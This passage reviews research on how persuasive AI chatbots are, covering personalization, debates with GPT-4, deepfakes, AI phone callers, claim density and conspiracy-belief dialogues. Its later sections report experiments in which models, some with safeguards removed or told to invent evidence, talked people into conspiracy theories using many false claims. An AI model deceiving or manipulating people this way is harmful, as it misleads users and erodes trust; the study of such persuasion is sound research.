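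The British conversations could also run longer, up to ten turns, while the Americans had to stop after six and spent a few minutes at most. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarize in one sentence the main argument that each person received, and the summaries were much the same in every version. Such short summaries cannot show how many facts a conversation contained, but the American conversations may have mostly repeated what a single message would have said. The motivational interview offered no new arguments, so its poor result also fits the idea that conversation helps mainly by delivering more material.

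The results may also differ because the British experiments used later models and covered hundreds of issues, while the American ones used two divisive issues. Argyle and colleagues also told the model to imitate ordinary citizens' attempts at persuasion in the direct conversations, but to play an expert when writing a single message. This may have made the conversations less persuasive than the messages.

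### Two kinds of tailoring

A persuader can tailor a message to facts known in advance or respond to what someone says. Suppose a campaign wants to persuade a retired nurse that Britain should admit more immigrants. Its database lists her age, sex and party, so it might send her a message about who will pay for pensions. A chatbot without the database could ask what worries her and, if she says hospital waiting times, talk about nurses recruited from abroad.

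Experiments on personalization usually test whether a model is more persuasive when it gets information about the person in advance. But in almost any good conversation, the model also adapts to what the person says, even in the "unpersonalized" group. A small effect of personalization in a chat therefore shows that advance information adds little to what the model can learn by talking, and responding to the individual may still be useful.

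Tailoring to known facts works only if people differ in which message persuades them. Suppose message A moves half of voters by 8 points and the other half by 4, while message B does the reverse (the figures are invented). If everyone gets the same message, the average effect is 6 points. If an AI picks the better message for each voter with probability p, the average effect is 8p + 4(1 − p), so:

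gain from tailoring = 4p − 2

An AI that always guesses correctly gains 2 points, and one that is right 60% of the time gains only 0.4. The gain is also small if the two messages work almost equally well on each voter. If the better message moves each voter by 6.5 points and the worse one by 5.5, even perfect guessing adds just half a point. In their advertising experiments, Coppock and colleagues found little evidence that campaign advertisements worked much better on some groups than on others, which suggests that such small differences may be common.

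### Messages matched to personality or demographics

The most favorable results for tailored text come from Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. They asked ChatGPT to write messages on consumer and political topics for people with particular psychological profiles, including personality traits. An advertisement might promise an outgoing person more time with friends and an anxious person more security. Of the 33 effects they tested, 30 were in the predicted direction and 20 were statistically significant. If tailoring did nothing, we would expect about half to be in that direction and only one or two to be significant.

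This is good evidence that psychological tailoring can help, but counting significant results doesn't show how much. In some of the experiments, each person also judged several messages. Someone who sees a message about friends next to one about security can easily say which suits them better, but might react to either in much the same way if they saw it alone.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether tailoring made political messages more persuasive to 8,587 people. Microtargeting means using data about individuals or small groups to aim different messages at them. GPT-4 wrote some messages using facts about the reader and others without them. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing the type or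 number of facts did not help. Argyle and colleagues also compared a tailored message with a generic one and found no clear advantage for tailoring, even though GPT-4 had the reader's religion, income, occupation and political views.

Matz and colleagues' results may have differed because personality traits indicate what appeals to someone more directly than age or education does. The subject may also matter. An advertiser can choose from a phone's many selling points, while the strongest argument for a policy may be the strongest for nearly everyone.

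### Live debates with personal data

In their study of model size, Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that tailoring might help more in a conversation than in a short text. The best-known test of this is *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people took part in 600 online debates, half against another participant and half against GPT-4. The debates covered 30 political and social questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms.

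Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5, and the team then randomly assigned them a side to argue. They had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion, then rated their agreement again. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The team instructed GPT-4 to use this information to choose persuasive arguments, and to write only one or two sentences at each stage.

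Salvi and colleagues reported changes in the odds that a participant's final rating was closer to the opponent's side than a given point on the scale. The last column of the table gives these results as numbers of people, assuming that 30 in every 100 participants ended up on the opponent's side after debating a person who had no information about them.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval | People per 100 on the opponent's side |
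|---|---|---|---|
| Person without personal data | – | – | 30 (assumed) |
| Person with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 27 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 34 |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 44 |

Under this assumption, the 81.2% increase in odds means about 14 more people in every 100. Only GPT-4 with personal data was significantly more persuasive than the ordinary human opponents.

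According to the study's abstract, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This figure comes from the same odds (1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 0.644) and leaves out ties. It applies to random pairs of participants, one who debated GPT-4 with personal data and one who debated an ordinary human opponent, compared by how far they agreed with their opponent's side. If half of the pairs tied, the person who debated GPT-4 would agree more in about 32% of all pairs and less in about 18%. The figure does not mean that GPT-4 changed 64% of participants' minds or was 64% more persuasive.

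In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data had an advantage over human opponents of 0.36 points on the five-point scale, equivalent to 9 points out of 100. This cannot be compared directly with the British effects, which were measured against a control group. People in the other three conditions tended to move toward the side they had been told to argue, so part of GPT-4's advantage may come from keeping people from being persuaded by their own arguments.

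### How much of that was personalization?

Testing whether the personal data helped requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it, because GPT-4 and the human opponents differed in many other ways. The original article reported a significant difference between the two versions of GPT-4 (P = 0.04), but this was a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07).

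The personal data might therefore have made no difference or a very large one. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. Judging by the width of the interval, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if personal data truly increased the odds by about 84% or more. The correction weakens the best-known evidence that personalization makes conversational AI more persuasive, but it is not evidence that personalization has no effect.

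Another reason for caution is that GPT-4's debate text was very similar with and without personal data on measures such as length, emotional tone and analytical style. The model could still have chosen different arguments, which these measures might not detect.

Human opponents were no more persuasive when they had the personal data, and their estimated effect was slightly lower than without it. They had only a few minutes to work out what a stranger's age and job suggested about their views on school uniforms, which a model can do almost instantly. But the interval around this estimate is also wide, so the debates don't establish that GPT-4 uses personal data better than people do.

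### The small gain in the British experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues' British experiments had enough participants to detect a much smaller effect. The team tried three ways of using information about the persuadee:

- **Adding it to the instructions.** The model received the participant's initial rating and written explanation of their view.
- **Training on it.** The team fine-tuned models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal information.
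- **Using it to choose replies.** The reward model took the information into account when scoring possible replies.

The second and third methods also used nine other facts, including age, education, party, trust in AI and how important the participant considered the issue. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. By comparison, telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

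Most other experiments are far too small to detect an effect of 0.43 points. Under the assumptions used earlier to calculate sample sizes, a study would need about 19,000 people per group. Argyle and colleagues' null result and Salvi and colleagues' corrected one are therefore both compatible with the small British gain.

The true benefit of tailoring might also have been larger in the debates than in Britain. In the debates, GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at a time, so picking the right argument mattered more. A chatbot that can make two dozen points in a conversation will probably make one that matters to the listener, even with no personal information in advance. It can also adapt to the listener's replies, which makes information collected beforehand less useful.

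A campaign that already holds the data may want to use it, since adding a few facts to a prompt costs almost nothing, but someone building a persuasive chatbot would gain more from choosing a good model and good instructions. This conclusion applies to thin profiles, because the experiments gave models a list of demographic and political facts and sometimes a short explanation of the person's opinion. Argyle and colleagues point out that information that is harder to obtain might help more. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months would have told it about their worries and their friends, and none of these experiments tested that kind of information.

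### Political video and deepfakes

AI can also generate realistic video. In 2021, Ben Tappin, who co-led the British experiments, and his colleagues tested whether ordinary political video persuades better than the same words in text. Their two experiments, published in *PNAS*, used 72 political clips and included 7,609 Americans. For each clip in a participant's selection, the researchers randomly assigned the participant to watch the video, read a detailed transcript or receive neither.

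Video made people more likely to believe that the event in the clip had happened, but it had much less influence on their attitudes and intentions. The difference between watching and reading was at most about as large as the difference between reading and seeing nothing. Video could be up to about twice as persuasive as text, but political messages of this kind usually have small effects.

Video had no advantage in Chen and colleagues' experiment on college tuition for immigrants either, where every chatbot did better than the campaign-style video. The video was much shorter than the conversations and argued its case differently, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of format.

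Deepfakes are video or audio recordings that AI has fabricated or altered, often to show real people doing or saying things they never did. They could be more influential than ordinary campaign video because seeing an event makes people more willing to believe it. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) compared fabricated videos of public officials with the same misinformation presented as text headlines or audio recordings. Up to half of a sample of 5,750 Americans found the deepfakes credible, but the videos were no more convincing than the headlines or recordings and did not provoke stronger feelings.

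This seems to conflict with the finding that people are more likely to believe what they see on video. Perhaps a transcript feels like a secondhand description, while a news headline or a recording carries some authority. The fabricated videos may also have had small visual flaws that made viewers suspicious. AI video has improved a great deal since they were made, so newer deepfakes might be more credible.

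In *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2021) tested a fabricated video of a politician in an online experiment with 278 people. Those who saw it liked the politician less than the control group did, but their opinion of his party did not change. Among a smaller group whom the video was designed to offend, opinions of both the politician and the party were lower. This is some evidence that tailoring adds to the effect, but it comes from a small part of a small sample. The experiment also had no text version, so it cannot show whether the video did more damage than a false headline would have.

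### Does a voice help?

Speaking could make an AI seem warmer or more human than typing does, but it also limits how much the AI can say. In the contest with champion debaters, the AI's typed replies averaged 294 words, which would take about two minutes to say aloud at 150 words a minute. Listeners also can't skim a reply or go back to a statistic. If AI persuades largely by giving people a lot of information, it loses part of its advantage in a phone call.

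Older research with human messages found a similar trade-off. Chaiken and Eagly (1976), in *Communication Modality as a Determinant of Message Persuasiveness and Message Comprehensibility*, presented the same arguments in writing, on audiotape and on videotape. An easy message was most persuasive on video and least persuasive in writing, but a message that was hard to understand was most persuasive in writing. Voice might therefore work better for a simple appeal or a personal story than for a conversation full of figures.

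In the largest experiment with AI callers, Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University and his colleagues tested the narrower question of whether listeners find men's voices more persuasive in politics. This is hard to test with human callers, because men and women may also choose different words and arguments. With AI, the team could give every caller the same instructions and change only the voice.

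*Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study published in *PNAS*. In May and June 2025, the researchers recruited about 4,300 American adults and asked for their views on government spending on defense and on aid to the poor. Each participant then discussed one of these issues in a live phone call with an AI that sounded male or female. The researchers chose these issues because people commonly associate defense with men and aid to the poor with women.

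The gender of the voice made no meaningful difference to how persuasive the AI was overall. However, *The Sound of Persuasion*, an abstract from the university's research group, reports that taking positions that clashed with gender stereotypes made female-sounding callers less persuasive, but not male-sounding ones. Such an effect may not show up in an overall average, but it is less certain than the overall finding because estimates for particular combinations of voice and position are based on fewer people.

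Both groups heard a voice, so comparing them cannot show whether a call persuades better than a typed conversation. Human canvassing is only a loose guide. Kalla and Broockman's telephone conversations had half the effect of their doorstep conversations about immigration. However, the calls were about a different subject, prejudice against transgender people, and both formats involved speech. Barari and colleagues compared recorded speech with text and found them about equally credible, but the speech was a fabricated recording of an official, which cannot answer objections as a caller can.

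Other qualities of a voice may matter more than its gender. University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes research by Kimberly Hyun on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and volume. Hyun analyzed more than 7,000 business pitches on the television show *Shark Tank* and over 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, then ran four experiments with advertisements. Speakers were more persuasive when their voices resembled the listener's or, for a mass audience, the average voice.

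The television and crowdfunding results are only correlations, since nobody randomly assigned the speakers' voices. The experiments are stronger evidence, but they tested advertising, where people may care less about the outcome than they do about a political issue. If the effect carries over to politics, a campaign could in principle give each listener an AI caller who sounds a little like them, because software can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio.

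A good human caller also adjusts to how the other person sounds, which current voice systems do poorly. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* quotes a June 2026 paper by Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, who tested four leading systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on calls in which the speaker's tone mattered. All four acted on the words alone. They ended calls with people who were crying but insisted nothing was wrong, and they signed up callers who agreed in a plainly sarcastic tone. The systems weren't trying to change anyone's mind on these calls, but a persuader with the same weakness would take a reluctant "I suppose so" as a yes instead of asking about the doubt, as an experienced canvasser would.

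## Which arguments and features of the text do the persuading?

The leading explanation for AI's persuasiveness is that a language model can make many specific claims quickly. Persuaders who make more claims tend to change more minds, and an AI becomes less persuasive when it has to write less and more slowly. Researchers don't yet know why extra claims help, and some results don't fit the explanation well.

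### What counts as a claim

A fact-checkable claim is a statement that someone could check as true or false. Claim density is the number of these claims a persuader makes in a conversation. In their British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o list the claims in every message, leaving out anything obvious or widely known. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

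Suppose a chatbot is arguing that a town should make its buses free, and the persuadee worries about the cost. It could give either of these replies (the town and figures are invented):

- **Dense in claims:** "Hallowby made its buses free in 2019. Within two years, passenger numbers had risen by 40% and car traffic in the center had fallen by 8%. The scheme costs £6 million a year, and parking charges pay for all of it."
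- **No claims:** "You're right that buses cost money to run. But imagine turning down a job because you couldn't afford the fare to get there. A decent town makes sure that everyone can get to work, including people who can't afford a car."

The replies are equally long, but the one about Hallowby contains five claims: when the buses became free, what happened to passenger numbers, what happened to traffic, what the scheme costs and who pays. It would still score five if all of them were false. The other reply scores zero because it contains only common knowledge, an imagined case and a moral judgment.

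### How the prompted strategies ranked

The table ranks the eight sets of instructions in the British experiments by their effect compared with the basic request to persuade, which moved attitudes by 8.3 points. The effects are averages across all the experiments, but the claim counts come from the third experiment, which used only commercial models.

| Instructions | Technique | Effect compared with the basic request (points) | Claims per conversation |
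|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present facts and evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose freely among the other techniques | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Give many reasons and rebut objections | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Basic request | None specified | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the persuadee's own moral values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
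| Deep canvassing | Ask questions and listen before arguing | −1.5 | 2.4 |

This is nearly the opposite of what Kalla and Broockman found in door-to-door canvassing, where arguments alone had no detectable effect but conversations with stories and patient listening did. A canvasser can describe something that really happened to them. Under the mixed instructions, the model was supposed to talk about someone it had recently met online, whom it would have had to make up. Listening also uses up turns in a short typed conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their ranking shows how well these techniques work when an AI uses them, not in general.

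Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation was 0.77, but its interval was wide (0.09 to 0.99).

The type of claim also seems to matter. In the third experiment, the social norms instructions produced almost as many claims as the debate instructions but were about 2 points less persuasive. A social norms claim such as "Most people in your area support this" can be checked, but it gives a skeptic little reason to agree.

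Claim counts also don't fully explain the reward model's effect. When it chose the Llama models' replies, they contained 1.15 more claims per conversation and were 2.3 points more persuasive. At 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims would account for about 0.35 points. The reward model may have picked better claims, or replies that were better in some other way.

Newer models may make more claims even when their instructions stay the same. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gave a newer model a persuasion prompt from the British experiments and counted 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in those experiments. But the 0.70 is an average over many models and instructions, so the newer model may explain only part of the increase.

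### Slowing the AI down

Instructions change many features of a text at once, so the ranking cannot show that the claims themselves persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effects of reply length and speed more directly in the contest with champion debaters. They randomly assigned some people to an AI that had to roughly match the debaters' reply length and response time.

The models didn't follow word limits exactly, so the team calculated a new target each day:

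next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the desired average length, p is the share of the data already collected, and M is the model's average length so far. If the desired average is 51 words and the first 40% of replies averaged 60, the next target is (51 − 24) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
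|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | – |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | About 12 | −4.2 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | About 5 | −4.1 |

The restricted AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters (the interval for the difference was −1.7 to +1.6 points). The AI's conversations were almost as long with the restriction (6.4 turns) as without it (6.5), so people giving up sooner doesn't explain why it lost its lead.

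This is good evidence that length and speed together cause AI's advantage, but the experiment changed both at once, so we can't separate their effects. Shorter replies also have less room for explanations and answers to objections. People's ratings suggest that information was the main loss. On 100-point scales, ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by 6 or 7.

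The total number of claims seems to matter more than their density. The restricted AI was less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, even though it made more claims per 100 words (roughly 3.4, compared with 1.9). Shorter text was also denser in *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, where a concise version of the chatbot wrote 52% fewer words than the standard version but made only about a third fewer claims.

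Hackenburg and colleagues then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. Each group's average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' persuasive effects, and the fit was about as close among the human groups alone. When the team considered the numbers of claims and words together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

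The R² of 0.89 describes group averages, so it doesn't mean that the number of claims explains 89% of the change in any one person's mind. The researchers also didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and a persuader who knows more facts may also argue better. The number of claims doesn't easily explain why the restricted AI and the coached debaters tied, because the AI made more than twice as many. The debaters may have chosen better claims or compensated in some other way.

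### Why would more claims help?

Hackenburg and colleagues describe three ways that making more claims could persuade people, but they cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A persuader who makes more claims might be more likely to hit on the one that matters to the listener. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims, which would be the peripheral route in the elaboration likelihood model.

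The second possibility is easy to put into numbers. If each claim has a 5% chance of being the one that convinces someone, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. Each additional claim helps less than the one before, which fits the data, since Hackenburg and colleagues plotted claims on a logarithmic scale. But the other explanations could produce the same curve, because the tenth reason may add less weight than the first, and 37 claims may not look much more impressive than 30.

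Information about the persuadee hardly helped in the British experiments, which hints that AI doesn't persuade mainly by finding the right argument for each person, though someone's age and party may reveal little about which argument will convince them. AI's effect also lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did, which hints that people weren't only counting claims, since an effect from counting should fade quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid replies may persuade partly by leaving people less opportunity to think of objections.

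### Confident, moral and friendly language

Schoenegger, Salvi, Liu and colleagues, who ran the quiz with paid persuaders, propose that AI persuades by sounding certain. They counted "maximizers", words such as "completely" and "totally", in the chats. Claude used more of them than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers more often followed persuaders who used them. Multiplying these two relationships gives an estimate that maximizers account for about 1.5 of the roughly 8 percentage points by which Claude led the human persuaders. The estimate for the number of words was larger, at 4.8 points in the combined analysis, but too uncertain to rule out zero.

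The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Nobody randomly varied the wording, and the counts ignored context, so "totally" would count as a maximizer in both "totally wrong" and "not totally sure". DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive. In the contest with debaters, the AI used fewer maximizers than the humans, and adjusting for such words did not reduce its lead. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where a partner who sounds sure might know the answer, than in an argument about policy.

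*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that Carrasco-Farré (2024) found AI arguments more complex and harder to read than human ones. In the quiz, Claude wrote at about an eighth-grade reading level, while the human persuaders wrote at a level between third and fourth grade. Carrasco-Farré also found more moral language in AI text, according to Poungpeth and colleagues.

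These comparisons describe how AI writes, but they don't show that complex or moral language persuades. The British experiments randomly assigned moral reframing and found that it made the models less persuasive. But moral reframing means appealing to a listener's values, which is not the same as using more moral words. The effect of emotion is also hard to isolate. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) found that asking models for emotional persuasion can make their language more cognitively complex, so comparing emotional and rational prompts would test both differences at once.

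A positive tone may help persuaders in general without explaining AI's advantage over humans. Quiz takers were more likely to follow persuaders whose wording was more positive, but Claude's wording was no more positive than that of the human persuaders. This measure captures emotional tone, not politeness.

### Does AI need to understand the persuadee?

A persuader might also succeed by working out what the other person knows and wants, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game to test this with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025.

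In one version of the game, three proposals for AI policy each affect safety, the speed of development and public trust, making nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target doesn't know four of the facts and starts out preferring C, but would choose B if they knew everything. To win, the persuader must reveal a particular two of the four missing facts and withhold the other two.

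Someone who reveals facts at random will rarely win. If they pick a fact n times, possibly repeating some, their chance of success is:

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The result peaks at 7.5%, with six picks.

Persuaders could see what the target knew and valued in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask or infer it in the "hidden" condition. The target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts, a person playing an assigned role, or a person using their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

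| Target | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to discover the target's knowledge and values for itself, it did no better than chance against the bot. It asked fewer questions than human persuaders and revealed about twice as many facts, which often ruined its case. The same approach worked on people playing the target. With the same information hidden, o3 asked them an average of 0.4 questions per game and revealed 4.4 facts, and it won about half the time. The bot would have accepted its proposal in only 2% of those games.

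People were easier to persuade than the bot, partly because they volunteered what they wanted, which the bot never did. Some may also have agreed to the persuader's proposal when it looked as good as their own. Their choices almost never served their assigned values worse than the bot's would have, so bad choices alone don't explain the difference.

The results show that a model can persuade people without first working out what they think, but they are weaker evidence that o3 lacks theory of mind. Moore and colleagues note that o3 may have failed because it struggled to plan several steps ahead or because the bot was an unnaturally unhelpful partner. The experiments with people were also small. In the one that used people's own values, the team excluded more than half of the games because the target's first choice didn't match their stated values, leaving only 41 games for o3.

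Knowing what the target thinks probably matters more in this game than in most political conversations. A persuader in the game can lose by revealing one fact too many, but when a chatbot makes 37 claims about a policy, a few that don't interest the listener usually do little harm.

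## Can AI persuade people of false things, and does persuasiveness cost accuracy?

AI can talk people into false beliefs about as effectively as out of them, unless its training or instructions prevent it. In the largest experiments, several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. But there is little evidence that false claims persuade people better than true ones.

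### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suggested that earlier corrections of conspiracy theories had failed because they didn't address the evidence each believer had in mind. One popular alternative explanation is that conspiracy theories meet psychological needs, such as a wish for certainty or control, so believers resist evidence against them.

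This is the DebunkBot study that Wardle and colleagues criticized. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a sentence, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who leaned toward believing it then had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with the model. In a randomly chosen group, the model was given each person's reasons and rating and argued against the theory. In the control group, it discussed an unrelated topic.

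Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In both, people who heard the counterarguments lost about a fifth of their initial belief. Most of them still leaned toward believing the theory in the first experiment, but 27% ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was only about 6 points among people who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview.

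The effect had not detectably faded two months later, whereas AI's effects on political attitudes usually shrink considerably within a month. About 14% of participants missed the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. That is a small sample, and the model was arguing for the side with the better evidence.

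### A correction and several replications

In June 2026, *Science* attached a warning to the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September. The main analyses now include 2,044 people, and the average fall in belief is still about 20%. The more detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so the corrected ones may differ slightly.

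Other experiments support the main result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it twice at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). A separate European team found that chatbots also reduce belief in conspiracy theories about health (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*). Members of the original team have reported similar results for antisemitic theories (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*) and for chatbots that people take to be human (Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*).

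Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied a belief closely tied to party loyalty by recruiting 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Conversations that fact-checked each person's own claim reduced their confidence in it, compared with a control conversation and with a simple statement that the claim was wrong. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information. The strongest election deniers changed the most, though they also had the most room to change.

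The approach also works on new conspiracy theories, but the effects have been smaller. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested it after the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both cases, conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a control conversation. A static list of information lowered it by only about 1 point.

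The list may have failed because it could not address people's own reasons. In *Just the Facts*, the effect did not weaken substantially when a single message tailored to the person's belief replaced the conversation, when the AI's replies were half as long, or when people were told that the AI was trying to persuade them. It weakened substantially only when the AI was instructed to persuade without factual evidence and arguments.

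### Talking people into them

Persuaders can also present false evidence. In the quiz with paid persuaders, Claude talked some people out of correct answers. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. The first version, titled *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, appeared in January 2026 and covered only GPT-4o. The team later added an experiment with four newer models, bringing the total to 3,996 participants.

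Participants named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75, so their ratings could rise or fall. An automated fact-check classified 91% of these theories as false. The team randomly assigned each person to a model that argued either for or against the theory. In the experiments below, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against it (points) | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
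|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

Standard safeguards made almost no difference to GPT-4o. The ordinary version argued for the theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as a version the researchers had trained not to refuse. The fourth newer model, GPT-5.2, usually refused to promote the theories.

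These are changes from before to after the conversation, with no control group. Costello and colleagues left one out because neutral conversations had hardly changed beliefs in earlier experiments.

GPT-4o shifted beliefs by similar amounts on average whether it argued for or against a theory, but large shifts were more common when it argued against. With the version without safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one. People also rated the AI that promoted theories as more informative and less adversarial, perhaps because it was defending ideas they already found somewhat plausible.

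Afterwards, everyone who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to another copy of GPT-4o, which rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49 to 99 during the first conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

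This shows that people can abandon a false belief they have held for a few minutes, but not that a correction would work as well weeks later. Someone using AI to spread a conspiracy theory also would not provide a correction.

People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. In the experiment with newer models, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22. Arguments for a theory raised the share who would post in support by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of these increases was clearly larger than chance. The experiment measured intentions, since nobody published a post.

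### More persuasion, more errors

Costello and colleagues allowed their models to lie. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly did not allow this in the British experiments on model size, training and instructions, but many of the models' claims were still false. The team used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. If scores above 50 count as accurate, 81% of the claims were accurate.

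Models persuaded people most when instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence, but these instructions also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under them, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The table shows how other changes affected persuasion and accuracy.

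| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model chooses the Llama models' replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Large Llama model told to use made-up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

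The combination of settings that the team estimated would persuade best produced 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average condition produced 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person talking to an AI with that combination would therefore hear roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and roughly 16 accurate claims instead of five.

In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, according to Science News. The reason is unclear. The models may have repeated errors that were common in their training text, or they may have had less true material to support some of their points. An AI checked the claims and could have been politically biased itself, although its verdicts tracked those of professional fact-checkers.

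### Do the errors themselves persuade?

The British results could mean that false claims are especially convincing, or that a model trying to make many claims gets more of them wrong. David Rand, who worked on both the British and the election experiments, favors the second explanation. He told Science News that a chatbot that needs many facts will "run out of good ones" and then use worse ones.

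Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling the large Llama model to use made-up information, which made it less accurate but no more persuasive (last row of the table). But the model's error rate rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is weak evidence about what would happen if a model made false claims much more often. After accounting for the total number of claims, the team also found no sign that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive.

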